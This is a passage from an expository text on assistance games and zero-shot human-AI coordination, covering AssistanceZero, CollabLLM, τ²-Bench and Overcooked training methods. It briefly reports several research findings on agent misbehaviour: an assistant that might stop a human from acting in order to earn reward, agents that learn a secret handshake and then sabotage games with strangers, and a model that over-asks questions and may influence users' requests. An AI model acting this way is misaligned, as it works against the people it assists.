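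The two-phase robot misses these opportunities because it finishes learning before it starts the task. While it is learning, it can't prepare anything. It also doesn't know which situations will come up, so it has to ask about everything that might matter, including the wok on an evening when nobody used it. Once it starts work, it gains nothing by leaving a decision open until Ana shows what she wants, because it no longer learns. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a program that advises people instead of acting for them. The program learns while it helps, so it can reduce its uncertainty about the person's goals and biases where this matters for its decisions.

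### A pot of soup

Suppose Ana wants the soup either in the freezer for next month or in the fridge for tomorrow's lunch, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The robot earns 10 points for putting the soup in the right place and loses 10 for the wrong one. It loses 1 point for interrupting Ana with a question. Ladling the soup into tubs earns 3 points wherever she wants it stored.

If the robot ladles and then guesses, its expected total is $3 + \tfrac12(10) - \tfrac12(10) = 3$. If it asks instead of guessing, the total is $3 - 1 + 10 = 12$. But it can also ladle while Ana does her own work. When she makes room in the freezer or puts out her lunch bag, the robot learns where the soup should go without asking, and the total is $3 + 10 = 13$.

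| What the robot does | Ladling | Question | Putting away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladles and guesses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Asks, ladles and puts away | 3 | −1 | 10 | 12 |
| Ladles until Ana's own move reveals the goal | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

Waiting gains only one point over asking at once, and only if Ana reveals her goal without being asked. Suppose she does this with probability $q$, and the robot asks only if she hasn't. Waiting then yields $13 - (1-q)$ points on average, which is never worse than asking at once. If the delay loses $d$ points because the soup is sitting out, the robot should wait only when $d$ is smaller than $q$.

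Her move may also mislead the robot, since she might be clearing the freezer to look for ice cream. If the robot acts on a move that points to the right place with probability $p$, it can expect $3 + 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 7$. This beats asking only when $p$ is above 0.95. Because a wrong finish loses much more than a question does, the robot should ask unless Ana's behaviour is nearly conclusive.

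A robot can use this kind of reasoning to plan its questions without solving the whole game. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks a person to choose between two actions while it is working. It uses the expected value of the answer to decide what to ask and when, so that it asks sparingly.

Others try to avoid inferring the goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) train an assistant to increase the person's "empowerment", a measure of her ability to control what happens around her. They argue that this is easier than inferring a goal when there are many possible goals, or when nobody can list them. In Ana's kitchen, such a robot might clear one shelf in the fridge and another in the freezer, so that she could use either. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea from a single time step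 to longer stretches of behaviour, and warns that even slightly wrong reward functions can lead an assistant to do harm. But an objective that only keeps Ana's options open doesn't favour the freezer over the fridge, so she would probably have to put the soup away herself.

### A fixed human model makes the game a POMDP

To read anything into Ana clearing the freezer, the robot needs a human model, a rule $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ that gives the probability of each of her actions in each situation for each possible goal. Once the designer fixes this rule, Ana becomes part of the robot's environment. If the robot takes action $a^R$ in state $s$, the probability that she does $a^H$ and the kitchen ends up in state $s'$ is

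$$P(s', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

This is a POMDP in which only $\theta$ is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit Shah and colleagues with the result, call it an assistance POMDP. The coordinator in the original assistance game had to choose a rule for the human as well, whereas here the robot searches only over its own actions. Its belief changes by Bayes' rule:

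$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Suppose the model predicts that Ana clears freezer space on 80 percent of evenings when she wants to freeze the soup, and on 10 percent of evenings when she doesn't. After she clears some, the robot's belief in "freezer" rises from 50 to about 89 percent. Putting the soup in the freezer without asking has an expected value of about 7.8, and asking first has a value of 9, so the robot should still ask. The best policy for the POMDP already determines when to ask, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it.

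A wrong human model gives the robot wrong beliefs, however carefully it plans, as happened with the simulated learners in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

### Why trial and error produced an idle assistant

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft-like game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has over $10^{400}$. Its world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. A player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Here $\theta$ is the finished house, which only the human can see. A correct placement or removal earns the pair a point, and an incorrect one can lose a point. The houses come from people who were asked to build any house they liked, and none of the test houses appeared in training.

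Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many rounds and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it was given the plan, but without the plan it produced the assistant that contributed about 0 percent of the house.

PPO has to use the noisy shared score to learn both what the human is building and how to help. An episode can last 1,500 steps, so it is hard to tell which actions raised or lowered the score. The assistant's early blocks mostly lost points, so it learned to avoid building or, in some runs, to place and break the same block repeatedly.

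The best of many modified versions built about 7 percent of the house and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 191. That assistant earned reward only for its own blocks and received an extra training signal for choosing the right block type. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it might earn more by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

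### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero, their alternative, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know where each move leads and what it earns. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore has a network that reads the history $h$ of the game so far and produces four outputs, which Laidlaw and colleagues call heads:

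- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, a probability for each type of block that the finished house might have there.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each thing the human might do next.

Before acting, the assistant runs a tree search, which tries out possible continuations of the game. At each point it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

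$$Q(h, a^R) + c\; \pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of that action in the search so far, $\pi^\phi$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is large for promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight. The program then samples a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state.

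The program scores the step by averaging over possible goals, weighted by the goal head's probabilities. If a cell has a 70 percent chance of being stone in the finished house and a 30 percent chance of being empty, placing stone there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points. The program scores the human's simulated block using the prediction made after her move, since a block she places is evidence about the house. It scores the assistant's block using the earlier prediction, because the assistant's move reveals nothing about the goal.

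When the search reaches a new situation, it runs the network to get predictions and passes the estimated value back up the tree. It repeats this 100 times per decision during training, then favours the actions it tried most often.

After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, averaged over time steps:

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \lambda_{\text{policy}}\, D\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi^\phi\big) + \lambda_{\text{value}}\, \big(\hat V - G\big)^2 - \lambda_{\text{goal}} \log \hat p(\theta \mid h) \\ & - \lambda_{\text{human}} \log \hat p(a^H \mid h) + \lambda_{\text{old}}\, D\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h) \,\|\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid h)\big) \end{aligned}$$

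Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The policy term pulls the policy head towards the actions the search favoured. The value term compares the predicted reward with $G$, the reward that followed. The goal and human terms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true house or to what the human did. The last term keeps the goal predictions close to those the network made when it first played the game, because the goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses.

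The goal term probably does the most to solve PPO's problem. During training, the program has the plan of the house, so it can give the network the correct prediction to learn from, even in a game where the assistant did nothing useful.

Working with a simulated human that imitated real players, the trained assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its lead over PPO. In a smaller comparison, removing the network's memory cut the share of the house it built from 25 percent to about zero. The order in which the human builds apparently reveals much more about the goal than a single view of the half-built house.

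### Which simulated human to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible. Three others imitated recordings of five people, who played 18 games in total. An experienced player acted as assistant in half of the games. The last three models used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search for good moves but keeps it close to what the imitation model would do. The table shows both reinforcement learning models, along with the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

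| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted them badly, as earlier work with the cooking game Overcooked also found. Imitation predicted individual actions best but fell behind as small errors accumulated over a long game. The piKL model predicted actions slightly less well than imitation but built at about the human pace.

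They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL humans seemed to do best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising humans did worst. The model that predicted single actions most accurately was not the best one for training an assistant, much as Milli and Dragan had found for inferring goals.

The piKL human model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its planning does not favour actions that teach the assistant, although the recordings it is based on may contain some teaching. In Milli and Dragan's terms, the assistant is close to a literal robot, because it is trained to interpret behaviour that mostly just pursues the goal.

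### Minecraft results

With the piKL human, the final assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained much as language models are now. One learned to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal, as a code-completion tool does, and saved the human about five actions. The other started from that predictor, then learned to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings. It built 3 percent of the house and saved about four actions.

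In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

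Like the robot ladling soup, the assistant could sometimes help while knowing very little about the finished house. For example, it could dig out the foundation as soon as the human had outlined it. It also learned from the human's ordinary repairs. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The comparison with imitation is less decisive than the ratings suggest, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine games of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it but didn't collect more data. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, since a rater would struggle to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. The study does show that a best response to a simulated human can help real people, at least in a game where $\theta$ is a precise plan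 and both players can see every block.

### How well an efficient learner can do

AssistanceZero keeps the human model fixed while the assistant learns. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study the case where the human and the assistant both learn. Their game has $T$ short rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play starts.

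They measure success by assistance regret:

$$\text{Regret}_\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_R^{t}; \theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have scored, if chosen knowing the whole sequence of preferences. The second is what the learners scored as their policies changed. If the best pair would have scored 900 points over 1,000 rounds and the learners scored 700, their regret at $\alpha = 1$ is 200. A smaller $\alpha$ sets an easier target. The learners succeed if regret grows more slowly than $T$, because their average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero. The comparison covers both policies, so regret also rises when the human's actions convey her preferences poorly.

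Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that succeed at $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent of the best possible reward. The human runs a planner that uses past preferences to choose policies for both players, and she follows her own. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so for each human action it separately tracks which responses have led to high reward. It has to adapt each time the planner changes the policies, so regret stays low when the human rarely changes her policy and the assistant adapts quickly. Regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, or to $\sqrt{T}$ if the two agree in advance on a code for announcing changes.

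No efficient algorithm can do better than 63 percent in every game, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. To see the difficulty, suppose Ana has six possible goals and can make only two gestures, which do nothing except inform the robot. The robot knows three routines, which satisfy goals 1, 2 and 3; goals 4, 5 and 6; and goals 2, 3, 4 and 5. Once the robot has attached a routine to each gesture, Ana can make the gesture for the routine that satisfies her goal. She and the robot therefore have to choose two routines that together satisfy as many goals as possible. The best choice is the two routines with three goals each, which cover all six. A robot that starts with the routine that satisfies the most goals covers four, and can then add only one more.

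This is the maximum coverage problem. Checking every pair is easy with three routines, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as gestures and routines are added. Picking the most useful remaining routine each time is fast and guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible value. With $k$ gestures, each pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best selection, so after $k$ picks the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best value, which is never more than $1/e$.

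In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to improve on that share in general. It is NP-hard even to distinguish problems in which some $k$ sets cover everything from problems in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63 percent. With an efficient learner that beat $1 - 1/e$ in every assistance game, we could make this distinction by turning the coverage problem into a game like Ana's, drawing goals at random, letting the pair learn for long enough and checking whether its average reward rose clearly above 63 percent. That would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, so it would imply that RP = NP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Most complexity theorists believe that RP and NP are different.

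The 63 percent is a limit on guarantees across all games, so a particular household robot could do far better. In the gesture example, the difficulty disappears if Ana has a different gesture for each goal, because the robot can then match each gesture to the best routine. The positive result also holds only if the preferences are fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing how the pair had played, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, any learners would lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average. Extending the guarantees to a long task with one fixed goal, such as building a house, is still an open problem.

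### Conversations as shared tasks

Language gives Ana a signal for almost any goal, but people often start a conversation without fully stating or knowing their goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation as an assistance game in which the messages are the actions. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would earn reward for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

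In the same year, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model in a similar way. RLHF usually rewards a model for its next response, so it favours an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better answer later. Wu and colleagues instead score a response $m$ by how the conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid c, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(c, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

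Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal, and $f$ is a possible continuation. $R^*$ combines success at the task with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for text that the user has to read and write. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the sampled continuations, and looking two exchanges ahead proved a good compromise between quality and cost.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on writing, coding and mathematics tasks. In one coding example, the simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model assumed that the user wanted to convert everything to lower case and drop common words, and it ended up writing an incorrect program. The trained model asked about such choices first and wrote a correct program.

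With simulated users, task performance was on average 18.5 percent higher in relative terms than with the best baseline, but the absolute gains were small. On the mathematics problems, for example, the original model reached 12.5 percent accuracy when instructed to ask questions, and the trained model reached 16.5 percent. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3 percent, but a language model gave those ratings, and training had rewarded similar ones.

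Wu and colleagues also ran a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent. People took longest with the original model when it was instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model seems to have saved time by asking better questions, since telling the original model to ask more slowed people down.

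The trained model still asked some questions it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent. A robot with the same problem would sometimes ask Ana where to put a pot of soup when she had already said "freezer". Training on whole conversations may also reward a model for influencing what the user asks for.

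CollabLLM's users only send messages. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with a user who also has to act. For example, when a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent can look up the account or enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk her through those steps. A language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone through 30 functions.

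The goal in these tasks is fairly clear, and the agent is mainly uncertain about the condition of the phone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analysis of assistance games assumed that the human and the assistant both see the full state of the world. In τ²-Bench, the agent and the customer each see only part of it, so talking to the customer is useful even when the agent knows exactly what she wants.

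On the telephone tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34 percent of the time, o4-mini 42 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 percent. All three models are now several generations old, and the comparison between conditions is more informative than their scores. When the agent controlled the phone itself, its success rate was about 20 percent higher, so part of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer rather than finding the fault. In 2026 researchers were still using the benchmark to test new training methods, as in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

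The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16 percent (6 percent critical) on the telephone tasks, compared with 40 percent (12 percent critical) on the shopping tasks of an earlier benchmark. They achieved the lower rate partly by restricting what the simulated customer can do. It uses the phone in response to the agent's requests and doesn't plan repairs itself, whereas a real customer might restart the phone halfway through the diagnosis.

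## Training a robot for human partners it has not met

A robot sold to thousands of households can't practise with each of them first. It has to train with simulated people, as AssistanceZero did, and then work with Ana from the first evening. This is called zero-shot coordination, which means working well, from the first attempt, with a partner never met in training. The easiest simulated partner to create is a copy of the robot itself. Training with copies, called self-play, needs no data about people and has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, but it tends to produce poor teammates.

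### Why self-play suits opponents better than partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain the difference between competition and cooperation with two small game trees. In both games, the agent moves first and expects the human to reply perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent goes right, which gives it 3 points if the human makes her best reply and 7 if she makes the wrong one. In the shared-payoff game, it goes left because she can then go right and earn 8 for both of them. If she goes left by mistake, they both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

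The same holds for larger games. Let $\pi_R^*$ and $\pi_H^*$ be perfect play by the agent and the human, and let $J$ be the agent's expected score. For any other human policy $\pi_H$,

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) \ge J(\pi_H^*, \pi_R^*) \;\text{ if her loss is its gain}, \qquad J(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) \le J(\pi_H^*, \pi_R^*) \;\text{ if they share the score.}$$

If an agent has learned to play perfectly, its training score is the lowest it will get against a human opponent but the highest it can get with a human partner.

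Ana can lower the score without making a mistake. If she and the robot meet in a narrow passage, they can get past each other if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Each of these is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one convention more or less by accident and never meets a partner who follows the other. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess at once.

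### Onion soup for two

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and know what earns points, so the agent is uncertain only about how its partner will play. The study used five kitchens:

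| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way in a tight space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what is nearest |
| Coordination Ring | Going round a narrow loop without colliding |
| Forced Coordination | Passing things across, since neither cook can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

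Pairs of people played each layout online, and Carroll and colleagues kept between 12 and 17 recorded games per layout. They split the recordings at random and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as a practice partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person when they tested the agents.

Some agents trained only through self-play or in a population of three agents that practised with one another. Another agent trained by PPO with the first imitation model as its partner, so it learned a best response to a fixed human model. It usually had to begin in self-play, because agents that started with a competent human model often never learned to cook, and the model earned the points instead.

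The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better and came closer to an agent trained with the proxy human itself.

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners on the two layouts where the computation was feasible. One planner worked out the best moves for both cooks, made its own first move and then replanned. Its score dropped sharply with the proxy human, largely because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as it did. A planner that knew the proxy human's exact policy did well. But when the planner relied on the other imitation model instead, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the computation manageable, both cooks always took a single predetermined action in each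 situation, so no random move could break the loop. The two imitation models were trained on recordings of the same kind of play. Even a fairly good human model can therefore be dangerous if the robot plans as though it were exact.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of the learned agents. The agent trained with the human model scored highest on three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents on the rest. Overall it did significantly better than both, but its lead was smaller than with the proxy human. The result also depends somewhat on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including some where the person did nothing and many where the person mainly tested the agent, for example by getting in its way. A household robot will presumably meet people who behave like this too. With those games included, the advantage over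 the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

Real people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter even when someone stood in it. People learned to move aside, but the proxy human couldn't learn and kept blocking the way.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation model plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with it sees more kinds of situations. That variety might help even if the model played nothing like a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on arbitrary layouts and seeing whether self-play then did better. No one reported a convincing answer for several years, and in the meantime most researchers worked on the partners used in training.

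### More varied practice partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dropped the human recordings altogether. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. They first train 32 agents separately in self-play, with different random starting values, and save each one before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives a pool $\mathcal{P}$ of 96 partners. They then freeze the pool and train a new agent to do well with a partner drawn from it at random:

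$$\pi_R = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[ J(\pi_P, \pi) \big]$$

Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and earlier versions of the agents stand in for less skilled people. Since these partners can't change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Including unskilled partners in training greatly improved the agent's performance. An agent trained only with the finished versions delivered 4.7 soups per game with a proxy human, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With an untrained partner, the figures were 1.0 and 8.6. Also varying the partners' network architecture brought no further gain.

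In an online study with 114 people, fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play, a population trained together, and an agent trained with an imitation model, and people preferred it to all three. This shows that a robot can learn to work with people without data about them. It doesn't show that such data are useless, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout for their imitation models, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

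All 96 partners are also trying to earn the same points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where training with such partners fails. The kitchen accepts onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the pool learns to cook onions. A person who dislikes onions may fetch tomatoes anyway. The agent trained with that pool still drops onions into her pot, which makes a mixed soup that doesn't match any order.

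They therefore give each practice partner a hidden reward of its own:

$$R_w(s, a^H, a^R) = w^\top \phi(s, a^H, a^R)$$

Here $\phi$ records events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. The algorithm draws many random values of $w$. For each, it trains a pair in which one player pursues the hidden reward and the other pursues the game score. It then removes near-duplicates by comparing how often each event happens with different partners. Finally, it adds partners that pursue the game score and trains the final agent to maximize that score with the whole pool. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing, though not for a person who adapts.

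With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, their agent scored 277.9, while the three rival agents scored between 15 and 24. Sixty volunteers, divided among five layouts, preferred it when they could play however they liked. When they were told to score as highly as possible, its lead disappeared on two of the three onion-only layouts. People who want points may do what the agent does best, so a high score doesn't always mean that the agent is helping them do what they want. The designer also has to choose the list of events, which is harder in a real kitchen, where Ana may care about things the designer never thought of.

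### Partners that are different on purpose

Random starting values and random preferences leave the variety of conventions partly to chance. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for new conventions directly. It uses cross-play, in which agents that trained separately play together. If a new agent scores badly with all the earlier ones, it presumably follows a different convention. Just rewarding different actions wouldn't work, because two cooks may take different paths to the same pot and so act differently at almost every step, yet a partner could work with either.

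An agent rewarded for low cross-play scores can easily cheat by starting with a "handshake", such as putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of itself will pick up the plate, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is not a copy, and the agent sabotages the game. The low cross-play score makes this behavior look like a new convention, but no person would play this way.

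The solution is to make the two cases hard to tell apart. In "mixed-play", a game starts with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play without notice. An agent that sabotages after a failed handshake now risks ruining a game it should win. For the $n$-th agent, training minimises

$$L(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi') - \beta\, J_M(\pi_n, \pi')$$

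where $\pi'$ is the earlier agent it works with best, $J_M$ is its score after the switch in mixed-play, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The algorithm's name is CoMeDi. In a simpler game on a balance beam, agents trained without the last term deliberately stepped off the beam in 16 percent of games with a stranger. Even a small $\beta$ stopped this, while a large one made the new agent copy the old convention too often.

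In Coordination Ring, an agent trained on these conventions had an average score of 3.68 with 25 people. The average was 2.48 for an agent trained without mixed-play, 2.08 for a self-play agent, and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which convention each person followed. Twenty of the 25 most often followed the first convention, which the algorithm had found by ordinary self-play. The self-play agent still had the lowest score, so much of its difficulty seems to have come from small departures from a convention it had already learned.

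*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps changing the practice partners while the agent learns. It builds on *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a generative model on games between simulated cooks. The model compresses a way of playing into a short list of numbers, $z$, and turns any such list back into a partner. New values of $z$ give partners whose play combines or falls between the styles the model learned from. The 2024 paper also fine-tuned the model on small amounts of human play.

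Chaudhary and colleagues freeze this model and add an adversary, a second program that chooses $z$ to make the partner difficult for the agent. If the adversary simply tried to lower the score, it would pick useless partners, and in one test it chose a cook who stood in a corner. They have it maximise regret instead:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_P, \pi_R) = J(\pi_P, \pi_P) - J(\pi_P, \pi_R)$$

Suppose one partner scores 200 with a copy of itself and 80 with the agent. Its regret is the difference, 120, so the agent has room to improve with this partner. A cook who stands in a corner scores 0 with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above zero. The adversary selects competent partners whom the agent handles badly, and switches to others once the agent has improved.

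In a study with 40 people, this method scored 38 percent higher than the previous best on a layout with two recipes. On Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of Liang and colleagues' method, possibly because both were near the maximum. The adversary can only choose partners that the frozen model can produce. This prevents it from creating partners that sabotage the task, but it may also miss habits that no simulated cook showed.

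### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they trained a single agent by self-play, meaning it practised only with itself, across many computer-generated kitchens with pots, onions and serving counters in different places. The agent could still work with unfamiliar partners, including people, in kitchens it had never seen. Jha and colleagues conclude that self-play is more promising for cooperation than most researchers believed.

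In a single kitchen, an agent can do well with a memorised routine, such as always using the top pot and moving clockwise. If the pots' positions change from game to game, it needs habits that depend less on particular squares, and these may also help it cope better with a partner who does something unusual.

Jha and colleagues got poor results when they trained standard models with varied partners as well as varied environments. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that failure in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and try to fix it. They estimate that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and that nearly all of them varied only the partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, trains in two stages.

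In the first stage, each practice partner trains in self-play over a distribution $\mathcal{M}$ of generated kitchens:

$$\pi_P^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[ J_m(\pi, \pi) \big]$$

Here $J_m$ is the score in kitchen $m$. This is the method of Jha and colleagues, run several times with different random starting values. As in fictitious co-play, Zhang and colleagues keep an early, a middle and a late version of each partner. In the second stage they freeze the pool and train the final agent, which meets a random partner in a random kitchen:

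$$\pi_R = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_P \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[ J_m(\pi_P, \pi) \big]$$

The pool was small, with six partners in three versions each.

So much variety makes it hard for the agent to learn what matters, and Zhang and colleagues help it with a second task. A network with memory condenses the game so far into a set of numbers, $z_t$. The agent chooses its actions from $z_t$, and another part of the network uses the same numbers to predict the next state of the kitchen. Training penalises the agent whenever it gave the true next state a low probability:

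$$L_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a^R_t) \big]$$

The full objective is the expected score minus $\lambda L_{\text{pred}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts. The prediction uses the agent's own action, $a^R_t$, but not its partner's. If the partner is about to drop an onion into the pot, the agent can predict the extra onion only if $z_t$ contains information about what the partner tends to do. The loss therefore trains the agent to model its partner without labels for the partner's skill or intentions. Separately trained agents scored clearly lower together when their training omitted this loss.

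Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a game where two agents score only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved to new places. Jha and colleagues' method worked with the goals in new places, but when the partner was also new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. So self-play agents can still form private conventions about which goal to choose, even after training in many environments.

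The Overcooked comparison gave the older methods an advantage, because they trained separately on each of the five standard kitchens, while the two methods that vary the kitchen did not train on any of them. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average score when agents from separate runs played together. It also scored highest on another 100 generated kitchens, where the methods trained on a single kitchen failed.

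Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with 73 people recruited online, randomly assigning each to one of two layouts, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five. Participants rated it best at adapting to them, less frustrating and less often in the way. Those five included CoMeDi, fictitious co-play and the method of Jha and colleagues, but not the adversarial method of Chaudhary and colleagues, so it isn't known which of the two newest methods works better with people. Nobody played in the 100 generated kitchens, so the evidence from people is limited to two layouts that were new to the agent but very familiar to the researchers who designed it.

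### What the agent represents about its partner

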